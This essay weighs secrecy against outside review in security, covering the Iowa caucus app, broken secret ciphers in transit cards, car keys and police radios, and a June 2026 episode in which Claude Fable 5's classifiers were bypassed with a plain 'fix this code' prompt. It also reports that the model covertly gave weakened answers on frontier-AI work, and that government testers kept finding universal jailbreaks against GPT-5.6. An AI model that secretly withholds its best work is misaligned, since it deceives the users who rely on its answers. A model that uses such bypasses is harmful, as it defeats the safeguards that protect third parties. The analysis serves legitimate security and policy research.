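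The app's contribution to the failure is less clear than the review's conclusion suggests. Iowa Public Radio called the app faulty, and KVIA, a television station, said the review explained a software outage that had kept precincts from reporting. The state party paid for the review and had reason to welcome a report that mostly blamed someone else, but none of these accounts describes an attack.

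The app did have a serious security flaw. ProPublica's *The Iowa Caucuses App Had Another Problem* reports that the security company Veracode examined it just after the caucuses and found that it sent data largely unprotected. An attacker could have intercepted passwords and vote totals, or changed the totals. Veracode's chief technology officer considered these mistakes elementary, but they apparently played no part in the delay.

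### Would openness have prevented it?

The answer differs for each problem.

| Problem | Effect on the night | Could outsiders have found it by examining the app? |
|---|---|---|
| Late release | Volunteers had little time to train | They did not need to; NPR had already reported that precinct leaders did not have the app |
| Conversion tool | The national committee halted reporting | Probably not, because it was a late addition that linked the results to another database |
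| Backup telephone line | Callers overwhelmed it | No, but they could have judged its capacity if the party had published it |
| Unprotected data | None known | Yes, as Veracode did within days of the caucuses |

The telephone line is the best example of how a little disclosure could have helped. If each of Iowa's 1,679 precincts had to telephone and every call took five minutes, the calls would total about 140 hours. With 20 people answering, that is seven hours, even if the calls are perfectly spaced. If the party had published the number of lines, anyone could have done this calculation, and an attacker would have learned very little from the number. One local party official had already told NPR about a volunteer in 2016 who spent half an hour trying to get through.

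The backup telephone line failed for a reason that also applies to layered safeguards. A line that is adequate when a few phones fail may be useless when an app causes trouble across a whole state, because everyone calls at once. The paper records were a better backup because they did not depend on the app or the telephone, and the party could take as long as it needed to check the results against them.

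A rehearsal of the whole process, from the volunteers' phones to the national committee's database, would probably have revealed more than an analysis of the app's code. The two parties could have held that rehearsal in private. Outside pressure might have made them hold it, but the main obstacle seems to have been that parts of the system were not ready until the last few weeks.

### What is left of the historical claim

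The Iowa case was a failure of reliability and organisation, and does not show that secrecy led to a security breach. The NPR article could not have shown this, because it appeared 20 days before the caucuses and reported only experts' fears. Secrecy did hide a security flaw that outsiders could have found, but there is no evidence that anyone exploited it. The absence of an attack does not show that secrecy worked either, because nobody knows whether an attacker tried.

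Iowa is better evidence for Jones's complaint that outsiders could not tell whether the system was ready. *Position* makes a similar complaint about language models, arguing that hidden safeguards prevent rigorous evaluation. In both cases, the public has to take the owner's word for how well a system works. The Iowa app's problems became public in a single night, but a weakness in a chat service's filters may take much longer to become public, particularly if the people who find it have a reason to keep quiet.

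The claim that excluding researchers can lead to severe breaches therefore rests mainly on Sony BMG, where legal threats delayed the analysts and attackers did exploit the flaw. One case shows that this can happen, which is all that *Position* strictly asserts, but it doesn't show how often it happens or that a hidden classifier carries the same risk as a hidden rootkit. Secret ciphers in car keys and transit cards allow a closer test because companies hid the design of a working defence from attackers.

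## Secret ciphers in transit cards, car keys and police radios

Transit cards, car keys and police radios rely on ciphers, which scramble information using a secret key. The makers of three widely used systems hid how the ciphers worked as well as the keys, although under Kerckhoffs's principle hiding the keys should be enough. Outsiders eventually worked out the ciphers in all three systems and found serious weaknesses.

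### MIFARE Classic and the Dutch court

Philips Semiconductors, which later became NXP, introduced the MIFARE Classic contactless card in 1994. Transport companies used the chip in London's Oyster card and in the OV-chipkaart, a ticket planned for all of the Netherlands. Other customers used it to control doors, including at ministries and military bases. The card and reader must authenticate each other with a shared key before the card releases its data.

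In December 2007, Karsten Nohl and Henryk Plötz told a hackers' congress in Berlin that they had worked out much of the cipher. They left out some details because they feared legal action. Nohl, Evans and colleagues published the full account the following year in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*. They had reconstructed the cipher from photographs of the chip taken through an ordinary microscope, and found no sign that NXP had tried to disguise the circuit.

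The key had only 48 bits, which allows about 280 trillion possibilities. An array of 64 programmable chips could try them all in under 50 minutes. The card also used random numbers to make each exchange with a reader different, but it had only 65,535 of them and ran through the whole series every 0.6 seconds. Because of this and another flaw, an attacker could do most of the calculation once and reuse the results against many cards. Nohl and colleagues thought this might make an attack profitable even for bus tickets.

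A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the same cipher by studying the messages between cards and readers, using a device that cost about €40 to build. The best attack in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) needed one or two exchanges with a genuine reader and recovered the key in less than a second. An attacker could then copy a card or restore it to an earlier state, for instance to get back money already spent. It helped that Nohl and Plötz had published part of the design and that the rest resembled the cipher in another NXP product, whose description was already on the internet.

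The secret had therefore stayed out of public view for about 14 years. Buziaulane's 2008 blog post *BPN 1163 A faulty chip remains a faulty chip* claims that a Chinese firm had been selling copies of the chip since 2004. If that unconfirmed claim is true, at least one company had learned the design much earlier and had no reason to warn anyone.

The Nijmegen group told the Dutch government and NXP about its results in March 2008 and planned to publish in October. NXP wanted the group to wait until 2010, and in July it asked a court in Arnhem to block publication. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, NXP argued that turning the cipher's design into an attack still took considerable expertise, and that attacks would become easy once the tools were public. NXP also said that some customers would need years to change their systems.

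The court refused on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* summarises the court's reasons. Freedom of expression under the European Convention on Human Rights covered the paper, and anyone who wanted to restrict it had to show a pressing social need. The judge found that the university had acted with due care, and that any damage would come from NXP's faulty chip and not from the article. That last finding doesn't answer NXP's practical argument, because publication can lead to more fraud even if the manufacturer is to blame for the flaw.

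Garcia and colleagues pointed out that transport companies also record journeys centrally and look for signs of fraud, so a copied card might not work for long. This second layer may be one reason customers were slow to replace the chip. Seven years later, *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards* (Meijer and Verdult, 2015) still described it as the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world.

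### Megamos Crypto and the English court

An immobiliser prevents a thief from starting a car without its key. The engine won't start unless a chip in the key proves to the car by radio that it holds a secret number. Several manufacturers, including Volkswagen and some of its luxury brands, used a chip called Megamos Crypto.

*Dismantling Megamos Crypto* (Verdult, Garcia and Ege, 2015) describes three attacks on the cipher. In one, which took 30 minutes in all, the researchers started the car's engine with a device that imitated the key. Another took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop but worked only on cars whose manufacturers had chosen weak secret numbers.

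The researchers had planned to publish in August 2013. Volkswagen and the French defence group Thales, which had developed the cipher, asked the English High Court to stop them from publishing an unedited version. The researchers refused to cut the paper, and on 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted a preliminary injunction, as The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) reported. According to Bitdefender (2015), the court was concerned that "car crime would be facilitated". A preliminary injunction applies only until a trial, and BarnoldLaw (2013) warned that later evidence could change the case considerably.

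Roel Verdult still spoke at the conference, but left out the technical core of the paper. He and his colleagues also published a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string of characters calculated from its full text. The hash revealed nothing about the attacks, but it would let them prove later that they had finished the paper in 2013. They presented the paper on 12 August 2015, and USENIX (2015), the association that runs the conference, added it to the 2013 proceedings.

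During those two years, people went on driving cars with the same chips. A carmaker could choose a different immobiliser for new models, but it couldn't repair the cipher in keys that people already had. *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer* (Verdult and Garcia, 2015), a shorter account, includes measures that knowledgeable owners could take themselves against some of the attacks, advice they could have used in 2013.

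Thieves may have been able to get the cipher before the paper appeared. The researchers had found it in Tango Programmer, a tool for programming car keys that had been on sale online since 2009, and anyone with the necessary skill could have reverse-engineered the same program. It is hard to establish whether thieves did so, because starting a car with an imitation key need not leave any trace of the method.

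### TETRA and the shortened key

TETRA is a European standard for two-way radio. Police forces and emergency services use it to talk to each other, and operators of pipelines, railways and electric grids use it to control equipment. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which maintains the standard, adopted a family of secret encryption algorithms for it in the 1990s. Manufacturers could see them only under non-disclosure agreements and had to protect them against extraction from their products.

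The algorithms all take an 80-bit key, but the export version, TEA1, reduces it to 32 bits before using it. Crypto Museum, a website about the history of encryption, reports that Philips Crypto developed TEA1 in 1996 and 1997. Other members of ETSI's expert group evaluated it, but no independent cryptographers did. According to one of the developers, the authorities would not have approved it for export with a longer key. Anyone allowed to read the specification could see the reduction.

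Three researchers at the Dutch security company Midnight Blue made the weakness in the TEA1 cipher public on 24 July 2023. In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe their work as the first public in-depth security analysis of TETRA. They found a TEA1 key in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. At the same speed, trying every 80-bit key would take more than 500 million years. With the key, they could listen to the radio traffic and send their own messages, which could be dangerous where the radio controls machinery.

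They had first reported the problem to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre in December 2021. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* describes the year and a half of private disclosure that followed, which gave manufacturers and users time to prepare.

Midnight Blue called the shortened key a backdoor. ETSI denied this and said 32 bits had been appropriate in the late 1990s. Midnight Blue responded by breaking TEA1 on a laptop from 1998 (Crypto Museum describes the exchange). ETSI may be right that export rules explain the weakness, but a buyer who knew only that TETRA radios had 80-bit keys could not have known how weak TEA1 was.

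In October 2023, ETSI's TETRA committee agreed unanimously to publish the algorithms. *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that ETSI decided to do so only after Midnight Blue had reverse-engineered them. A spokesperson told Critical Communications Today's *ETSI reveals TETRA algorithms* that secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s, but that public ones now protected government networks. ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Terrestrial Trunked Radio and Critical Communications Evolution (TCCE) Activity* (2023) says that a good algorithm should be just as secure after it becomes public because its strength lies in the key, much as Kerckhoffs had written 140 years earlier. ETSI (2023) also invited academics to review the algorithms. Cryptographers soon did, and *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms* examines another member of the family, TEA3.

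The decision covered the encryption between a radio and the network, but some users also add end-to-end encryption. In 2025, the researchers reported that one version of this extra layer also shortened its long key, this time to 56 bits (*Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*). Anyone who used that version to make up for a weak TEA1 key had added a second layer with the same kind of flaw.

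### Did secrecy cause the weaknesses?

All three systems had secret ciphers and serious weaknesses, but the secrecy didn't necessarily cause the weaknesses. Some had other causes, and buyers could have known about one of them from the start.

| Weakness | Probable cause | Did secrecy hide it from buyers? |
|---|---|---|
| MIFARE Classic's 48-bit key | A small, cheap chip | No, because the key's length was no secret |
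| MIFARE Classic's repeating random numbers | A design mistake | Yes |
| Weak secret numbers in some Megamos keys | Carmakers' choices | Yes, but publishing the cipher would not have revealed them |
| TEA1's reduction from 80 bits to 32 | Export rules, according to a developer | Yes |

The repeating random numbers are the best evidence that outside review would have improved a design. Nohl and colleagues describe a better generator that needs no extra hardware, and a competent reviewer would probably have suggested something similar before NXP sold a billion cards. The short key is much weaker evidence, because DES had a public design and its key was still only 56 bits long. A machine the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 could search every DES key.

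A published cipher might not have fitted on the MIFARE chip. One that had survived several years of public scrutiny would have needed about twice the circuitry and ten times as long for each exchange. Nohl and colleagues thought this was still fast enough for most uses, but they left open whether anyone could achieve good security in the space NXP had allowed.

### The secret designs nobody hears about

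Researchers usually write about a secret cipher only when they have broken it. Suppose companies have deployed 100 such ciphers, half of them sound, and researchers examine 20 of each kind. They publish 20 papers about the weak ones and perhaps none about the sound ones, since those results are hard to get into a conference. Someone who reads the papers will wrongly conclude that secret ciphers always fail. Ciphers that nobody has extracted are also missing from the count.

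TETRA may include a secret design that held up. Midnight Blue extracted TEA3 along with TEA1, but ETSI said in its report for 2023 that nobody had shown TEA3 to be weak.

Choosing a type of product before looking at how well it did can reduce the bias. Car immobilisers are suitable because four systems with proprietary ciphers were widely used. Researchers have broken all four. If half of all secret ciphers were sound and the four cases were independent, all four would be broken only about 6% of the time. The cases are not really independent, because all four manufacturers had to fit a cipher into a small, cheap component, but they are still stronger evidence than three examples picked because they failed.

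Open systems can hide flaws for years too. In March 2012, the developers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic, released a version with a bug later named Heartbleed. Anyone could use it to read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or the server's private key. The code was public, but too few people inspected it carefully, and the bug became known only in April 2014, after a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently.

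Heartbleed weakens the claim that open systems are safe because many people can check them. But the bug was a mistake in one program, not in the design of the encryption, and the developers released a fix the day it became public. It had lasted about two years, compared with 14 for the MIFARE flaws and 26 for the shortened TEA1 key. Three secret systems and one open one are far too few to compare averages, but the dates suggest that secrecy can make a flaw last much longer, particularly when the people who know about it are not allowed to tell anyone.

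### What would show that restrictions caused harm

To show that keeping researchers out led to a breach in a particular case, as *Position* warns it can, someone would need evidence for each of these points:

- Without the restriction, outsiders would have found or published the flaw sooner.
- The owner or the users would then have reduced the danger.
- Attackers exploited the flaw during the delay.
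- Earlier publication would not have helped other attackers just as much.

The MIFARE case doesn't fit the first point well. Researchers could buy a card at any time, and the cipher seems to have stayed secret for so long mainly because few of them tried to work it out. NXP went to court only after two groups had succeeded, and it lost. The case therefore provides much evidence about secret designs but little about excluding researchers, apart from the details that Nohl and Plötz withheld in 2007.

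Megamos is much better suited to a test, because we know that the paper was ready in June 2013 and became public in August 2015. An insurer or a police force could compare thefts of the affected models with thefts of similar cars that had other immobilisers. If thefts of the affected models rose during the injunction, thieves probably had the method already, and the court had mainly kept owners from learning about it. If the rise began only after August 2015, the judge's concern would look justified. The comparison would also have to exclude other ways of stealing a car without its key, so the police would need to know how each car was stolen.

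ETSI's restrictions lasted longest. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023), a presentation by Midnight Blue, estimates that the most capable adversaries probably had the specifications already, through theft or through manufacturers in their own countries. If so, the non-disclosure agreements mostly stopped academics, who would have reported the weakness. Listening to a radio leaves no trace, so it may never be possible to show who exploited TEA1 or how this harmed the people they overheard.

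The Sony BMG case remains stronger evidence on the third point, because attackers are known to have used the rootkit. The ciphers add evidence that secret designs can contain avoidable flaws for many years, and that legal restrictions can delay publication of those flaws long after their discovery. The cipher cases don't show how often this causes harm, or whether the harm is greater than the fraud and theft that secrecy prevents.

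### How much of this applies to a hosted classifier

NXP told the court that its customers would need months or years to change their systems, and cars with Megamos chips stayed on the road. A company that hosts a classifier can replace it within hours, so it loses much less when a secret leaks.

The same difference weakens the case for long delays in publishing. The Nijmegen group gave NXP's customers seven months before publishing, and Midnight Blue gave radio users a year and a half. A researcher who reports a jailbreak can reasonably wait until the company has changed its filter, but the change may take only days or weeks. A two-year injunction like the one in the Megamos case would probably outlast the model it was meant to protect. Longer delays make sense if retraining doesn't remove the weakness or if other companies' models share it.

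Nohl's team took the chips apart in private, which outsiders can't do with a hosted classifier. But the Nijmegen group got most of its information from exchanges with card readers, so a secret can leak through ordinary use even if nobody sees the hardware. The group also had a head start from a related NXP product, which supports McKenzie and colleagues' advice to keep filters separate from publicly available models.

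The largest difference between ciphers and classifiers is that ciphers have a precise standard of security. Finding a cipher's key should take about as much work as trying every possible key, so once researchers had the TETRA radio cipher TEA1, they could show conclusively that it gave 32 bits of protection instead of 80. Classifiers have no such standard, so reviewers of a published one could not certify that few failures remained. Publishing a classifier's design would therefore have less benefit than it had for TETRA, while attackers could use every failure they found.

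This supports keeping a classifier's details secret, but it should also make the company less confident. ETSI could say that a good cipher would be just as secure after publication, which no developer can say about a classifier whose protection depends partly on secrecy.

The history of TEA1 is the most relevant for developers of language models. The experts who evaluated it could see that the key was too short, but they had agreed to keep the specification confidential. A developer can weaken its safeguards just as quietly. For example, after customers complain about false positives, it can raise the score at which a classifier blocks a request. Outsiders may not notice, and employees or contractors who do may not be free to say so. Radio users could have protected themselves without seeing the whole TEA1 algorithm if someone who had read it had told them the real length of the key. For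 a classifier, the nearest equivalent is the share of attacks it misses when the testers know how it works, together with the test date and the version tested.

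## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a hidden restriction, a reported bypass and a suspension

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted organisations that defend important software, while Claude Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, was open to everyone. Within three days, Anthropic had apologised for hiding one of Fable's safeguards from users, and had withdrawn both versions because the US government had learned of a way around another safeguard. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how these events looked.

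### The safeguards at launch

Fable's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. According to Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company tuned these safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, and they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

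Handing a request to Opus 4.8 limits the damage because that model is much worse at cyberattacks. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on part of Google's Chrome browser, Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 40%. Anthropic reports in the system card that Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at these tasks. The safeguards flagged them after 27 turns on average, in attempts that could last 300, so Fable may do some of the work before the handover.

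Jamieson O'Reilly, an outside security researcher, saw the same behaviour when he tested Fable. In ACS's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*, he says that it passed every turn of real, authorised exploitation work to Opus 4.8. Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger, generalising from earlier models, warns in the same article that safeguards on language models have repeatedly failed against even lazy attackers.

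### What the safety margin does

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk uses, such as writing exploits, which professional testers need as much as attackers do. They are meant to allow benign uses, such as debugging. The fourth category, low-risk dual use, includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic doesn't consider these requests very dangerous but deliberately blocks a large share of them, and this overblocking makes up most of its safety margin.

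Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones start at 70. If the company blocks everything from 70 upwards, a jailbreak that lowers a request's score by 10 points will let through harmful requests that would have scored between 70 and 80. If the company blocks everything from 50 upwards, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would have scored between 50 and 60, which are harmless. To get a harmful request through, an attacker now needs a jailbreak that lowers its score by more than 20 points. However, the lower threshold also blocks every harmless request from honest users that scores between 50 and 70.

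The margin works only if the score reflects how dangerous a request is. A request to find flaws in someone else's software can look like a request to debug the user's own code, and may then score far below either threshold.

Fable's safeguards had an unusually wide safety margin. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of ordinary programming tasks, they interrupted 20.9% of Fable's attempts and handed them to Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8, so the safeguards removed about 70% of the new model's lead over Opus 4.8. Differences this small may be partly due to chance.

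Independent testers found a larger effect in science. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted refusals as failures, moving it from second place to 94th. According to the article, the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable's abilities directly. Testers with access to Mythos 5 can still measure the underlying model, but most outsiders don't have access.

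A company can narrow the margin once it has a better classifier. Anthropic later did this for biology, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the updated classifier blocks many fewer harmless requests than the one at launch.

### The restriction that users could not see

Fable had another kind of restriction at launch, which applied to requests for help with developing a frontier language model, such as building the infrastructure to train one. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively and with no notice to the user. Anthropic has since replaced the system card passage describing this, but Willison (2026) quoted it at length on his weblog.

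The original passage, which Zvi Mowshowitz also quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, said Anthropic could weaken the answers by modifying the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or retraining a small part of the model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. The share would be lower if they were heavier users than average, as they probably are, but the 0.03% figure is still a poor measure of how much the restriction affected them.

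Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that enforcing the rule automatically would avoid helping the people most willing to break it. These reasons don't explain why Anthropic hid the restriction. It probably did so because a visible block shows competitors what is restricted, while a hidden one, like the camera in Swire's example, can go unnoticed through many attempts.

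Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected several of their posts:

- Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models for his work in an underhand way.
- Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.
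- Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

Howard's objection would apply equally to a visible restriction. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if some were commercial, and that its serious mistake was hiding it.

Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. On 10 June, a spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The next day, Anthropic revised the system card to say that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over these requests too. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the new classifiers.

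### Why secrecy towards users is a different matter

When a company hides a classifier's threshold from attackers, a blocked user doesn't know exactly how the decision was made but still knows they were blocked, and can rephrase the question, complain or try another product. When a company secretly weakens an answer, the user isn't told about the restriction and may mistake the result for the model's best work.

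For example, a university researcher might ask Fable why her new method for training small language models keeps failing. If a classifier mistakes her for a competitor and Fable withholds the most useful suggestion, she may conclude that the method doesn't work. She won't report the false positive because she doesn't know about it, so Anthropic won't get the information it needs to correct the classifier. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred mistakes that lock out legitimate users because those users complain.

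The disclosure in the system card reduced the deception, but it gave readers who worked on language models reason to distrust all of Fable's answers in that field, because they knew some were weakened and could not tell which. Laboratories measuring how well Fable could do AI research had the same difficulty. After the reversal, they could at least count the requests that went to Opus 4.8.

The secrecy may not have worked very well against competitors either. A well-funded developer would probably read the system card of a rival's best model, and could then compare Fable's answers with those of other models. Users who hadn't read the 319-page card were the most likely to be misled.

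A visible block gives attackers more information than a hidden one. When Fable refuses a request, Anthropic's API returns the category of the refusal, which helps honest programmers but also lets automated attackers detect that a classifier has acted. Anthropic accepts this disadvantage when it blocks requests about weapons and cyberattacks, which makes it harder to justify hiding a restriction on AI development.

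### Amazon's report and the export controls

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that, shortly after the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak. A finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had much greater consequences.

The researchers had used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks from Fable. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to several media reports cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). Officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access to the model.

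The government imposed export controls the next day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to do this.

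The order was an odd response to a jailbreak because, as written, it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while shutting out an engineer at a British hospital. It fits the reported worry about Chinese access better, but Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to advanced AI.

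### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was just "fix this code". On 12 June, Anthropic said that the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

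The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had got through the safety margin but had not exposed any abilities unique to the new model.

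Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her opinion supports Anthropic's account, but Anthropic gave her the report. Techzine also considered the bypass minor at most, though it admitted knowing little about the details.

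The exploit code doesn't fully fit this account, because Anthropic's follow-up post lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable should block. A simple demonstration may well be harmless and useful to defenders, but the classifiers still let through a kind of output they were meant to stop.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that what Amazon's researchers obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence about what else people could obtain with the technique. If the same wording worked on software with subtler flaws, Fable might find vulnerabilities that weaker models miss. Anthropic doesn't say in either of its posts whether it tried this.

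Defenders of layers can still point out that no one has reported serious harm from the bypass. If Anthropic is right, the wide margin worked, since an attacker who got past its edge reached only material available elsewhere. Anthropic also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks and stop attacks that got past the classifiers.

Critics can reply that outsiders found the gap. Anthropic, government agencies and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, yet a request in plain words still got through. Perhaps the testers had noticed such requests and judged them harmless, but Anthropic does not say so. It also does not say that its own monitoring had detected the technique before Amazon reported it.

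### The repair and the return

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says any information that still gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive at launch.

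The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can stop nearly all old attacks and still do badly against new ones, so the figure is better evidence that the patch worked than that the defences as a whole became stronger.

On 26 June, the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that their negotiations had made "significant progress", according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*), and Fable began to return the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than it trusted the classifiers.

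Carmakers and transit companies needed years to replace a broken cipher, while Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in less than three weeks. Some of that time presumably went on negotiation, so the engineering may have taken less. Anthropic also announced the change, so researchers could tell that tests from early June and from July covered different safeguards.

Outsiders have confirmed some of Anthropic's claims much better than others.

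| Anthropic's claim | Evidence from outsiders |
|---|---|
| Fable hands dangerous cybersecurity work to Opus 4.8 | O'Reilly saw this in his own tests at launch |
| The bypass did not justify the suspension | Moussouris agreed after reading Amazon's report |
| Weaker models could produce the same results | The published comparison is Anthropic's own |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | FAR.AI found none in July, using publicly documented techniques |
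| The new safeguards are very strong | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre agrees, but only according to Anthropic |

Attacks on Fable 5 can succeed even without a universal jailbreak. After an automated campaign with 7,826 harmful requests, Franco (2026), who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, concluded that both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 remained "reliably breakable".

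### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed about Amazon's finding partly because there was no shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. Software engineers have for years used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate ordinary vulnerabilities. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

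The draft covers only cybersecurity and uses four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

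Assessors score each criterion and add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may then raise the level, for instance if the company has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw found in widely used software and made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have scored highly, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

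If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's bypass would probably also be rated level 0, even though it was easy to use. That rating would depend on what the researchers asked for. A demonstration on simple code shows only the minimum that a jailbreak makes possible, so assessors would need to try harder targets before they could confidently rate the bypass level 0.

The scale also counts secrecy as protection. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. This is reasonable for estimating the immediate danger, but the score may rise suddenly if the technique leaks. A company can also report a lower severity by persuading a researcher to stay silent, without fixing anything.

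An agreed scale would have given Anthropic and the government common terms for their dispute in June, but might not have settled it. The draft does not specify who decides the score if a developer and a government disagree, or the level at which a government should suspend a model. Techzine saw the proposal as an attempt by Anthropic to write the rules for the whole industry.

In its post on the scale, Anthropic still describes it as an early draft and asks for criticism. The company has kept the arrangement it used in June, releasing its next model on 1 September in two versions, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

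## Outside testing without full disclosure

A company that won't publish the design of its safeguards can still let some outsiders examine them. It can show the details to testers it trusts, pay strangers for the jailbreaks they find, or promise not to punish researchers who test its products uninvited. Whether these arrangements can replace open analysis depends on which outsiders the company allows to test, what they see, what they may publish, and who can end them.

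### Government testers and GPT-5.6

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK institute says this work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help developers secure their systems.

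OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the family of models that preceded Astra, describes one case in detail. The UK institute's testers could read the reasoning of the model that judges whether an answer is dangerous, had the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. A real attacker would have none of this. The testers reported the jailbreaks they found, OpenAI changed the system, and the testers attacked it again.

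In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without making it any less capable. OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the institute reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

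Four private firms also tested the safeguards for more than a month from 3 June 2026, with much the same visibility into the system. OpenAI says that before launch it mitigated everything they found, a firmer claim than it makes about the institute's findings.

OpenAI's own automated search produced more favourable results. It used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 graphics processor. With blocking turned off, the best universal jailbreak it found let the model complete 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, almost the same as the model's normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened them. Someone who saw only the 0% figure would think the safeguards much stronger than someone who also knew how quickly the institute had kept finding new jailbreaks.

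### What deeper access made possible

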